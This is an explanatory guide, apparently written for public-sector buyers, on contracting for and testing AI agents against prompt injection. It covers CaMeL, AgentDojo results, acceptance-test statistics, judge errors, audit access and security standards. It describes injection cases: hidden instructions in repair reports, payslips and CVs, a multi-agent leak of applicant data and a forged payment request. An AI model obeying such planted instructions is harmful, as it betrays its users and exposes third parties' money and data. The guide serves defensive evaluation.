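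4. The interpreter labels the address as coming from the report, and gives the same label to anything derived from it.
5. Before sending the letter, the interpreter applies a policy, which is a piece of code that allows or denies the action. Here, the policy might allow the email if the address is in the tenant register and otherwise ask the officer.

Suppose a dishonest contractor has hidden instructions in the report. An instruction to delete the tenant's file has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the model that reads the report has no tools. An instruction to return the contractor's own address gets through the first four steps, but the policy catches it at the fifth. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the work between two models, but his design lacked the last two steps and would have sent the letter to the contractor.

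The design also has a privacy benefit because the planning model never receives the documents. An agency could use a hosted model for planning and process the documents with a smaller model on its own computers.

### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test such designs in the simulated workplaces of *AgentDojo* (2024), which originally had 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests. Each security test combines an ordinary task with a planted instruction, and software checks whether the agent completed the task and whether it obeyed the instruction. Some later papers use an expanded set of 949 tests.

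The table compares CaMeL with an undefended agent and shows two later tests.

| Source | Tasks | Setting | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate (share of tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | All, with GPT-4o | No defence | 83.0% | 57.7% |
| | | CaMeL | 53.6% | 0% |
| *SecureClaw* | All | CaMeL | 29.9% | 0% |
| Garby and colleagues | Banking, with GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 0.4% |
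| | | CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 0% |

CaMeL blocked every attack when its policies were on, but the agent completed far fewer tasks, and the size of that loss is uncertain. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, ran the undefended agent but took CaMeL's figures from its developers because they could not fully reproduce them. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted the developers' code and got a much lower completion rate. Under attack, CaMeL completed more of its ordinary tasks than the undefended agent in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' comparison (54.5% against 50.0%).

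CaMeL completes fewer tasks partly because it commits to a program before it sees any data. If the repair report says that the tenant has moved and the new address is in another file, an ordinary agent can open that file, but CaMeL can do so only if its program allowed for this. Policies rule out further tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning them on nearly halved the completion rate. A careful organisation might not want an agent to do some of the lost tasks unsupervised, such as paying a bill using only the details in a file.

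CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for more capable models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL without policies on industrial maintenance tasks that involved several agents. Completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues report a seemingly better result for their own defence, a language model that removes suspicious instructions from outside text. The attack success rate was also 0%, and the agent completed 74.1% of ordinary tasks. But this defence is a filter, so its 0% applies only to the attacks they tested. CaMeL's design also helps explain its 0%, since injected text can't add a step to the program.

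Bhagwatkar and colleagues found software bugs, flawed scoring and weak attacks in AgentDojo and similar benchmarks. In the CaMeL developers' AgentDojo evaluation, one of the few attacks scored as successful was a false alarm, because the agent had only quoted a hotel review containing the text used to detect a successful attack. The attacks are now too weak to distinguish the best models, as GPT-5.5 with no added defence resisted all 949 in Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of the benchmark.

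### Gaps in CaMeL's protection

CaMeL's developers acknowledge that it does not fully solve prompt injection, and researchers have since found faults in how it tracks data. Garby and colleagues describe a program that starts with a marker set to "rich" and changes it only if an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the marker stays the same and CaMeL never labels it as secret, even though it now reveals something about the balance. CaMeL also loses track of untrusted text when a program inserts it into a longer message. CaMeL still blocked every attack in the benchmark runs with policies on, but a determined attacker might look for these gaps.

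Garby and colleagues built an alternative whose tracking rules have a computer-checked proof. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 75% of ordinary banking tasks, and across three models it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The proof still depends on the developer labelling data sources correctly and putting checks on every sensitive tool.

Protection can also fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with one agent that read a database of job applicants, a second that sent messages and a third that coordinated the other two. The database contained a hidden instruction. The coordinating agent correctly treated the database text as untrusted, but included it in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

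The researchers solve this by sending instructions and data between agents separately, so that the receiving agent's planning model gets only the instructions. Across five models on AgentDojo's tasks, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the new method. A buyer of a system with several agents should therefore ask how data labels pass from one agent to another.

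Policies are another weak point, because someone has to write them and keep them up to date. A reasonable-looking policy, such as one that allows email to any address ending in ".gov", fails if an attacker gets hold of one such address. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express rules about a whole run, such as "every rejected applicant must eventually receive a letter".

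### Checking the limits

These limits suit a contract because a buyer can inspect them in settings and code, and test them like other access controls.

| Limit | What to inspect | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The permissions of the agent's account | Use the account to attempt a forbidden action |
| No outward channel | Network rules and approved addresses | Put a link to a test server in a reply and see whether the server receives a request |
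| Fixed plan | The code that runs the plan | Request a step that isn't in the plan |
| Data tracking | The policies and the labels on data | Try to send an email to an address taken from an untrusted document |
| Human approval | The list of actions that need approval | Attempt each one without approval |

A tester can check the limits without deceiving the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers issued the forbidden tool call directly, as if an injection had already succeeded. The result then depends mainly on the software that enforces the limits, not on how persuasive the injection is. Some of these calls failed even without a defence, for instance because the agent had not yet retrieved the data the attack needed. A tester should therefore also run each call with the limits switched off, in a safe copy of the system, to confirm that the limits are what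 blocked it.

A test of this kind also stays valid for longer, because a new version of the model may respond differently to jailbreaks but doesn't change whether the agent has permission to send email. The buyer has to repeat the test only when the supplier changes the tools, permissions or enforcement software. The contract should also require a minimum completion rate for ordinary tasks with all limits switched on, since otherwise an agent that does almost nothing could pass.

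An agency that buys a hosted agent may be able to see its own settings but not the supplier's code. If the agency runs the agent's tools on its own server, and that server holds the passwords and checks every request, it can enforce and inspect the limits on those tools without access to the supplier's system.

### Harm within the limits

An attacker can still do harm through actions the agent has permission to take. In both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent, the user had told it to read a file and make the payment described there. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request, and the agent paid. CaMeL's developers consider this case outside their threat model. An agency can reduce the risk with an ordinary financial control, such as paying only suppliers whose bank details it has already checked.

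Agents that operate a computer through the screen have a similar problem, because their plan may correctly include clicking a button while the attacker controls what the button looks like. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extended CaMeL to such agents and tested an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice. Some added checks caught simple versions of this trick but missed a more carefully designed one.

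False text can do harm even when the model has no tools. David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI assistant to approve it for interview. Removing all the assistant's tools, including email access, would not help, because the applicant only wants a better score. The recruiter would have to read the CV, or at least not reject or shortlist anyone based on the score alone.

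## How should an acceptance test be written, and how much does passing it show?

An acceptance test gives a clear result only if the contract states in advance who may attack which version of the system, with what access and for how long, what counts as a successful attack, and how many successful attacks mean the system fails. A system that passes probably resists the attacks the tester tried, at about the rate measured. The result is weak evidence about attacks the tester did not try, and it may no longer hold after the supplier changes the system.

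### From a principle to a requirement

Suppose a benefits agency is buying an assistant that reads the payslips, tenancy agreements and medical letters that claimants upload, then drafts a decision for a caseworker to approve. Its first draft of the contract requires that "the system shall be robust to attack". Under this wording, the supplier could claim to comply after blocking one attack, and the agency could claim a breach after one attack succeeded.

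Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, describe a way to make such principles checkable. The buyer turns the principle into a requirement, then into a clause that sets a mandatory minimum, a criterion for comparing bids or a condition for acceptance. They write about how staff work with AI systems and have not yet tested the method in practice, but the same steps suit security.

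The agency's main worry is a claimant who hides text in a payslip telling the assistant to ignore the income shown. Its acceptance condition might read as follows, with invented figures:

1. These terms apply to release 2.3 of the assistant, with the model version, prompts, filters and permissions listed in the schedule.
2. The attacker is a claimant who can put any text or image in the documents for one claim and submit up to ten versions. The attacker knows which commercial model the assistant uses and can practise on it.
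3. An independent tester chosen by the agency shall have 20 working days to develop attacks on a separate copy of release 2.3, with unlimited queries, the text of the prompts and the filters' scores.
4. The agency shall then draw 1,000 past claims at random, remove the names and have caseworkers work out the correct awards. The tester shall attack each claim with up to ten versions of its documents. An attack on a claim succeeds if any version produces a draft award above the correct amount, although ten runs on the unaltered documents did not.
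5. Release 2.3 passes if attacks succeed on no more than four of the 1,000 claims, and if at least 95% of drafts from the unaltered documents are correct.
6. If release 2.3 fails, the supplier may correct it and pay for one more test, on 1,000 new claims. If it fails again, the agency may reject the system and recover its payments.

The second half of item 5 stops a supplier from passing with an assistant that refuses most documents. The clause leaves out theft of other claimants' data because the agency can prevent that through permissions. If the assistant's account can open only the current claim, an engineer can check that limit by trying to open another claim.

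An assistant with more powers would need a separate pass mark for each kind of harm. CAISI recommends looking at results task by task, since some tasks do far more damage than others. The five malicious tasks in one of its experiments ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. An agency might tolerate a few attacks that succeed in sending the email, but none that succeed in the ransom task.

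### How many failed attacks are enough?

If each attack attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees no successes in 300 attempts can therefore say with 95% confidence that the attack's success rate is below about 1%, meaning that a system with a true rate of 1% or more would produce this result at most about 5% of the time.

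By the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate after n attempts with no failures is about 3 ÷ n. Showing a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 attempts with no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this reasoning to eight public sets of harmful prompts. One of them, StrongREJECT, has 313 prompts, so a model that gives a harmful answer one time in 1,000 has a 73% chance of a perfect score. A perfect score on the largest set, which has 2,100 prompts, supports only the claim that the rate is below 0.14%.

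The table shows how the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, grows with the number of attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The agency's claimants get ten attempts each. To keep a claimant's overall chance of success below 1%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.1%, which again takes about 3,000 attempts with no successes to show. The sample clause avoids this conversion by counting claims instead of attempts, so its result already includes the effect of ten attempts.

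The clause also allows four successful attacks, because allowing none would fail many good products. The table compares it with a smaller test that allows none. Passing either test gives about 95% confidence or better that attacks succeed on less than 1% of claims.

| True share of claims on which attacks succeed | Chance of passing: none allowed in 300 | Chance of passing: four allowed in 1,000 |
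|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 99.6% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 44% |
| 1% | 5% | 3% |
| 2% | 0.2% | Under 0.01% |

A product ten times better than required would still fail the smaller test about a quarter of the time. It would almost always pass the larger test, which costs more. A product that only just meets the requirement will often fail either test, so bidders need to know the sample size before they set a price.

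Passing is weaker evidence when a product can take the test repeatedly. A product with a true rate of 1% has a 3% chance of passing a single test, but a 14% chance of passing at least one of five. The clause therefore allows only one retest.

An assistant that reads documents freely might well fail this test, since adaptive attacks have beaten most published defences. The agency should run a trial on available products before publishing the tender. If they all fail, it can ask for a narrower design, in which the model only copies figures from documents into a form. Ordinary software then calculates the award and compares the claimant's income with tax records. A hidden instruction could still put a false figure in the form, as a forged payslip could, but the comparison may catch both.

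### When attempts are not independent

The calculations are wrong if attempts resemble one another. Suppose a tester writes 30 hidden instructions and puts each into ten payslips. If each instruction either always works or never does, the 300 attempts provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones. If no attempt succeeds, the test then supports a claim that the success rate is below about 10%, not 1%.

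The formula for repeated attempts can also be wrong. In CAISI's experiment with five tasks, making 25 attempts at each raised the average success rate from 57% to only 80%, although 25 independent attempts with a 57% chance each would almost always include at least one success. The average was a poor predictor of the effect of repetition because the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. A tester should measure that effect by repeating the attacks.

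Suppliers' published counts are hard to use for the same reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected safety results from leading developers. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks and gave the attacker 30 attempts at each, while Google allowed 5 to 30 attempts depending on the task. None of these numbers can be used as n in the formulas above. A bare "0%" is even less informative, because it omits the number of attempts and may be rounded.

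A statistician can allow for related results if the tester records which attempts share an instruction or a claim. NIST's AI 800-3, published in February 2026, recommends a family of methods for this called generalised linear mixed models. On ordinary benchmark results from 22 language models, these methods often measured uncertainty more precisely than the usual calculations.

No statistical method can correct for attackers who adapt. Because the agency draws its 1,000 claims at random, the confidence limit accounts for sampling error, but it applies only to the tester's attacks on similar claims. If a claimant later finds a better instruction and posts it online, the success rate could rise from under 1% of claims to a large share of them within days. The tester has 20 days to develop attacks and try to find such instructions first, but the agency can't calculate the chance that the tester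 will find them.

### Errors by the judge

In the agency's test, software can usually compare two amounts of money to determine whether an attack worked. Many other tests require a judgement about text, such as whether a draft contains a false reason for an award. Testers often leave this to an automated judge, which may be another language model or a program that looks for certain phrases.

*Agentic Security* (2026) gives a formula for the share of reported successes that are real:

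> share real = πη ÷ (πη + (1 − π)φ)

Here π is the true attack success rate, η is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and φ is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The paper estimates that simple phrase-matching judges have an η of about 0.9 and a φ of about 0.3. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed. The judge counts nine of the ten real successes and 297 of the 990 failures as successes, so only about 3% of the successes it reports are real. The supplier's product appears to fail against 31% of the attacks instead of 1%.

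Language-model judges can also be badly wrong. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) made 225 automated attacks on each of two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. A judge rated 40% of the attacks on Claude as successful, but one of the researchers read those answers and found no usable harmful content. The judge had often mistaken a well-organised refusal for compliance. For GPT-4o, the manual check lowered the rate only from 61% to 46%, so the judge's errors also distorted the comparison between the models. The manual check has weaknesses too, since one person read each answer once and kept no record of individual decisions. But three other automated graders put Claude's rate at only 2% to 12%.

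*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar gap in a test where researchers sent the same harmful requests repeatedly. The attack success rate was 100% when measured by a check that looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model applied a detailed scoring guide, and 42% in an informal manual review.

Judges that miss successful attacks are more dangerous for a buyer, because they make a weak product look safe. If a judge recognises only half of the successes, 300 attempts with none reported support a success rate below about 2%, rather than the 1% they would support if the judge missed nothing. The agency can measure how often the judge errs by including known successes and failures among the answers it assesses. Staff should then read every answer that the judge counts as a success, plus a random sample of the rest.

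### Four ways to find attacks

The methods differ in cost and in how much a clean result means.

| Method | Main cost | Best use | What a clean result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Computing time and some set-up | Comparing bidders | The product resists those known attacks |
| Automated adaptive testing | An engineer and many queries | Measuring a rate over many cases | This software failed within its budget |
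| Expert red team | Weeks of specialists' time | Finding new attacks and flaws in the surrounding software | These people failed in the time they had |
| Bug bounty | Prizes, and staff to check reports | Finding attacks after launch | Little, unless the organiser knows how hard people tried |

A fixed benchmark is the cheapest kind of test, but it takes some work to use well. CAISI's staff spent several days fixing and extending AgentDojo before relying on it. In January 2026 CAISI published draft guidance for this kind of test, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments from procurement specialists among others. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, and acknowledges that benchmarks can't meet every objective. An international best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network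 of government AI institutes, does not cover red-teaming. A supplier could therefore follow good practice for benchmarks without having its defence tested against an adaptive attack.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has started a programme to test models on data kept out of their training, beginning with models that handle both images and text. The purchasing agency can do the same by keeping its 1,000 claims secret. To design its own tests, it could consult a four-stage draft method that NIST published in August, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

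People are better than fixed tests at finding new attacks. CAISI values public red-teaming competitions because entrants tailor their attacks to the target, as real attackers do. A competition can be fairly cheap, as Nasr and colleagues' was. The agency would have to run the competition on a separate copy of the assistant with invented claimants, and give entrants written permission so that they don't break the law.

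The agency could sensibly run a fixed benchmark on all the bidders' products first, then pay experts to attack the winner's. Software can adapt the experts' best attacks to the 1,000 claims to measure how often they succeed, which no small team could do by hand. The agency can add a bug bounty once the assistant is in use.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published guidance that the agency could turn into questions for bidders. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment, and justify why these steps are enough. It recommends that outsiders either gather the evidence or review it. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds a measure of the effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards. Developers can use this measure to model how many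 attackers would give up. Both publications concern users who misuse a model, so the agency would have to adapt them to claimants who hide instructions in documents.

### Is query access enough?

The tester in the sample clause can send queries and read the prompts and filter scores, but can't see the model's weights. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than queries. Their main reasons are these:

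- The number of possible inputs is vast, so a tester with only queries has to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a backdoor or another rare failure. A limited number of failed attacks can't rule out such failures without further assumptions.
- The tester can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. If the filter does all the work, a small change to its settings could undo the test result.
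- A developer who knows what the tester will ask can correct those answers and leave the underlying fault in place.
- With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input are most harmful, interfere with the model's internal workings directly, or retrain it slightly to see whether harmful abilities remain.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" also calls for auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. These can reveal shortcuts in development and help an auditor choose what to test.

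Suppliers reply that weights and training methods are valuable trade secrets, and that a leak could help criminals as well as competitors. Some also deny that inspection is the better method. Google argued to the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

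*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that query testing gives evidence about the actual system, works on any kind of model and is easy to repeat. But the paper still describes query access as the minimum an auditor should have.

Much of the secrecy problem can be solved in practice. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that lets auditors run calculations on the model's weights without copying them. Auditors could also write their tests using a mock version of the model, then send them to the developer to run on the real one. For full access, they could work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules already bind financial auditors, who see equally sensitive material.

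The security concern is still legitimate. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some calculations would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, and that nobody has yet designed an interface that is both secure and flexible enough. RUSI, a British defence think tank, held workshops on the risks of giving outside evaluators access to closed models. The resulting paper (RUSI, 2026) sets out the risks of different types of access and suggests ways to reduce them.

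The benefits agency would probably gain more from the prompts, filter scores, permission settings, logs and internal test results than from the weights. Its supplier may be able to provide all of these even if another company owns the model. Casper and colleagues themselves note that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks on language models, and a tester can try these with queries alone. Access to weights matters more for finding backdoors, or strings of apparent nonsense that people would be unlikely to think of. The agency should also ask for a copy with the filters switched off, so that the tester can measure how much protection depends on them. The report should state what access the tester had, because a clean result after a week of queries is weaker evidence than the same result after a month with the weights.

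### What should an audit cover?

A test measures how the assistant behaves, while an auditor judges whether the evidence as a whole supports the supplier's claim. In the agency's case, the auditor might notice that the 1,000 claims included no handwritten letters, although many claimants send them. The test result would then be accurate but would not show how the assistant handles those letters.

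*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, October 2026) presents the first list of requirements for AI robustness audits drawn systematically from research. The researchers screened 2,890 records, kept 74 papers and extracted 43 requirements, covering areas such as the scope of the claim, the auditor's access and independence, data quality, logging and reassessment. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. Overall, 81% of the ratings expressed agreement, and even the least popular requirement, on deciding which stakeholders to involve most, got 72%.

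Two respondents pointed out that the list neglected models and services supplied by other companies. The researchers added a 44th requirement, which nobody has rated. It requires auditors to identify these dependencies, assess what would happen if one failed or changed, and state how limited access to them restricts their conclusions. This may be the most useful item for the agency, whose assistant relies on another company's model.

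The survey is weak evidence that the requirements work. About 57% of respondents were aged 18 to 24, 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness, and only a third had taken part in an AI robustness audit or assessment. Some requirements, such as checking data quality or documenting findings, are also easy to agree with. The literature search looked for papers that mentioned practitioners and used interviews or surveys, so it may have missed technical studies. Most importantly, nobody has yet tried the requirements in a real audit or checked whether two auditors using them would reach the same conclusion. The agency can use the list to look for gaps in its contract, but a supplier's compliance with all 44 requirements is not proof of security.

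### After acceptance

The contract also has to cover later changes, including any that the model's developer makes without notice. Abbasi and colleagues recommend that contracts limit how a system may change, require notice and approval of model updates, and require logs of the version in use.

The agency can partly check the logged version by running the same 200 documents through the assistant every week. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a single different draft means little, but a clear shift in the error rate suggests that something has changed. An unchanged error rate doesn't prove that the model is the same.

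Repeating the full acceptance test after every small correction would be too expensive. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend reassessment at planned intervals and after important changes, including retraining, failures and newly discovered attacks. One of their respondents warned against reassessing after every minor change. The agency could match its response to the event:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
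| New model version | Full acceptance test before use |
| New prompts or filter settings | Rerun saved attacks, then adapt new ones to 300 claims |
| New tool or permission | Inspect the settings and attempt forbidden actions directly |
| Published attack on the same model | Try it within five working days |
| Suspected success against the live assistant | Suspend automatic drafting and investigate |
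| No change for a year | New attacks on new claims |

Saved attacks can show whether an update has made the assistant worse. They provide little evidence of how it would handle new attacks, because the supplier has had time to block the saved ones individually. Testing the same model on another platform is also no substitute for testing the assistant itself, and GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting results for each major way a model is offered.

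Urgent security fixes need an exception, because claimants could keep using a known attack while the supplier waited 30 days for approval. The contract can let the supplier install such a fix at once if it tells the agency the same day and the agency tests the new version soon after. For all other updates, the supplier should keep the accepted version running until the new one passes. A supplier that depends on another company's model can promise this only if its contract with that company allows it.

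The supplier should also have to report successful attacks on other customers that use the same model or prompts, within a fixed time such as 72 hours. The report should identify the affected versions and include enough detail for the agency to try the attack itself. The agency can then search its stored documents for the same attack and reopen any awards that depended on it. It can find past attacks only if it has kept logs of the documents, drafts and versions.

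Finally, the agency needs the right to suspend the assistant on reasonable suspicion, without first proving that the supplier broke the contract. Proof could take weeks, and a hidden instruction that works on one claim may work on thousands. The contract should state who can order the suspension, how quickly the supplier must act, and whether the agency keeps paying the supplier. The agency must also keep enough trained caseworkers to decide claims by hand, because managers will be reluctant to switch the assistant off if payments to claimants would stop without it.

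## Which standards and certificates cover resistance to attack?

As of December 2026, no widely used certificate outside biometrics shows that a machine learning system withstood specified attacks. Most certificates attest that a supplier manages risk in an orderly way, and some standards list security controls that a system should have. These certificates and standards can help a buyer choose a supplier, but they cannot replace an acceptance test.

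### What a certificate attests

Suppose three companies bid to supply the benefits agency's assistant. One has a certificate for how it manages AI risks. Another declares that its product has the controls in a European security standard, including logs, access limits and records of training data. The third submits a report from a laboratory whose testers hid instructions in the documents for 1,000 claims and changed the award in three.

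Only the laboratory report contains an estimate of how often the attack works. The controls would help the agency limit the damage from an attack and investigate it. The management certificate makes it more likely that the company will still be looking for new attacks in two years.

It also matters who did the checking. A supplier can do its own conformity assessment and issue a declaration, or an outside body can do the assessment and issue a certificate. An accreditation body may also have checked that the outside body is competent. "Compliant with ISO standards" in a brochure could mean any of these.

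| Instrument | What it can attest | Status in December 2026 | Who assesses | Does anyone attack the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation has a process for managing AI | Published in 2023 | Certification body | Not as part of the audit |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Someone analysed a neural network by a recognised method | Parts 1 and 2 published | Whoever does the analysis | Depends on the method |
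| ISO/IEC 27090 | Nothing, since it is guidance | Published in October 2026 | Nobody | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | A system and its developer have certain controls | European Standard since December 2025 | Supplier, buyer or outside assessor | The supplier must test security, but chooses how |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | A high-risk system has appropriate security | Not yet in application; supporting standard drafted | Usually the supplier | The draft standard includes adversarial testing |
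| FedRAMP (US) | A cloud service has the required controls | In operation | Independent assessor, then a federal agency | Yes, mainly with conventional attacks |
| Common Criteria | A product meets stated security claims | In operation, but designed for conventional products | Licensed laboratory and national certification body | Yes |
| AIC4 (Germany) | An AI cloud service meets set criteria | Published in 2021 | Auditor | The supplier does, and the auditor reviews the results |

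### ISO/IEC 42001 and the supplier's processes

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. The organisation has to assess risks and effects on people, choose measures to address them, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls in nine areas, including data, the system's life cycle and relations with suppliers. The organisation records which controls it uses, and why it leaves out the others, in a "statement of applicability".

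A certification body first reads the organisation's documents, then interviews staff and samples records. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), sets requirements for the certification bodies.

To check how a supplier manages prompt injection, an auditor might see whether its risk assessment covers hidden instructions, then confirm that staff carried out the chosen measure. If the measure was a monthly test, the auditor would expect twelve reports a year but would not test the system with hidden instructions themselves. The supplier could keep its certificate even if the reports showed that 30% of attacks succeeded, provided managers had accepted that risk under the supplier's own rules.

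The certificate may also cover only part of the supplier's organisation, such as its research office but not the team that runs the assistant. A buyer should therefore ask for the scope and the statement of applicability, and check that the certification body is accredited for this standard.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have written a separate standard, EN 18286, for the quality management that the EU AI Act requires of suppliers of high-risk systems. According to the iTeh standards catalogue, the formal vote closed in June 2026. This standard too concerns the supplier's processes, so conformity would not show how often an attack succeeds.

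### ISO/IEC 24029 and 27090

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is closer to testing. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess a neural network's robustness. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, meaning mathematical proof. It distinguishes several properties that an analyst might try to prove:

- **Stability:** the answer stays the same throughout a stated range of inputs.
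- **Sensitivity:** the output changes by no more than a stated amount.
- **Relevance:** the inputs that most influence the output are ones that ought to.
- **Reachability:** a system that acts repeatedly can, or cannot, get into a given state.

An agriculture ministry could use this vocabulary when it asks for a proof about a network that rates subsidy claims. But the standard sets no pass mark, so a supplier can follow the method even if its network fails. "Assessed under ISO/IEC 24029-2" is therefore useful only if the supplier also states the property it checked, the range of inputs and the result.

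ISO/IEC 27090 covers deliberate attacks on AI systems. ISO/IEC (2026) published it on 14 October after about four years of work. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page on an independent website, reports that the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection. The standard has about a page on each, describing the attack, the harm it can do, and how to detect and reduce it. An annex maps the attacks to stages of the system's life.

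A buyer can use the new standard, ISO/IEC 27090, as a checklist for a threat model. ISO27001security criticises it for largely disregarding accidents and attacks by insiders, so the buyer should add those, including the case of a contractor who poisons the training data. The standard offers guidance rather than requirements, so a bidder that calls itself "certified to ISO/IEC 27090" either has misunderstood it or is trying to mislead the buyer.

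### ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is the most detailed published list of AI security controls among these standards. ETSI is a European standards body that works mainly on information and communications technology.

The standard began as a voluntary British code. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) consulted on the idea between May and August 2024, and 80% of respondents endorsed it, according to DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. DSIT published its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* in January 2025 and submitted it to ETSI, which issued a technical specification in April. National standards bodies from more than 30 European countries then commented on the text, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026). ETSI adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December 2025,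 and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

The standard has 13 principles covering a system from design to disposal. Some provisions are easy to check. For example, provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires a developer that shares parts of a model with others to publish a hash of each part. An assessor can compare a downloaded file's hash with the published one, unless the developer only hosts the model and provides no file.

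Provision 5.1.2-2 is much harder to assess. It requires developers and system operators to ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". For the benefits assistant, an assessor would probably start by checking whether the supplier's threat analysis, required by provision 5.1.3-1, covers hidden instructions in payslips. The assessor would then look for a measure against them, such as an account that can open only the current claim, and read the report of the security test required by provision 5.2.5-1.

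The assessor must still decide how much testing is enough, because the standard does not specify an attacker, a number of attempts or a pass mark. One assessor might accept a test in which 50 known attacks all failed, while another might insist on adaptive attacks. The agency can remove most of this uncertainty by telling the assessor to judge provision 5.1.2-2 against the threat model and pass mark in its contract.

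A separate ETSI document, TS 104 216, is meant to give guidance on evaluating systems against the provisions. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported on 15 January 2026 that ETSI was still developing it. The UK government's guide to its code, Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, gives examples of how to meet each provision, including for a local council's planning chatbot, but deliberately leaves out how to verify conformity. Under the guide, "regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk, so a buyer who wants monthly reviews should specify that.

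Of the standard's 72 numbered provisions, 49 contain a requirement, marked by "shall", and the other 23 contain only recommendations, marked by "should". Two of those 23 are particularly important for resistance to attack. Provision 5.2.5-2.1 recommends independent security testers, and provision 5.4.1-2 recommends a new round of security testing after a major update. A supplier can therefore conform by having its own staff do the tests and, arguably, without a full retest after an update. The buyer can make both provisions compulsory in the contract.

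The standard also places duties on the buyer. An agency that deploys an AI system within its own infrastructure counts as a "system operator", and a contractor that deploys it for the agency can also count as one. System operators must test the system before deployment, with the developer's support, and keep logs. They must also rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. The contract should state which of these jobs the contractor will do, since otherwise each party may assume the other has done them.

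In January 2026 ETSI (2026) announced TS 104 008, which describes a method for automated, continuous conformity assessment. ETSI's reason was that one-off audits no longer suffice for systems that keep changing. The method is better suited to checking controls that software can read, such as permissions, logs and version numbers, than to finding new attacks.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to exploit weaknesses and change the systems' use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the systems' security measures must address data and model poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. High-risk systems include many that public authorities use for decisions about benefits, education, jobs, policing or migration.

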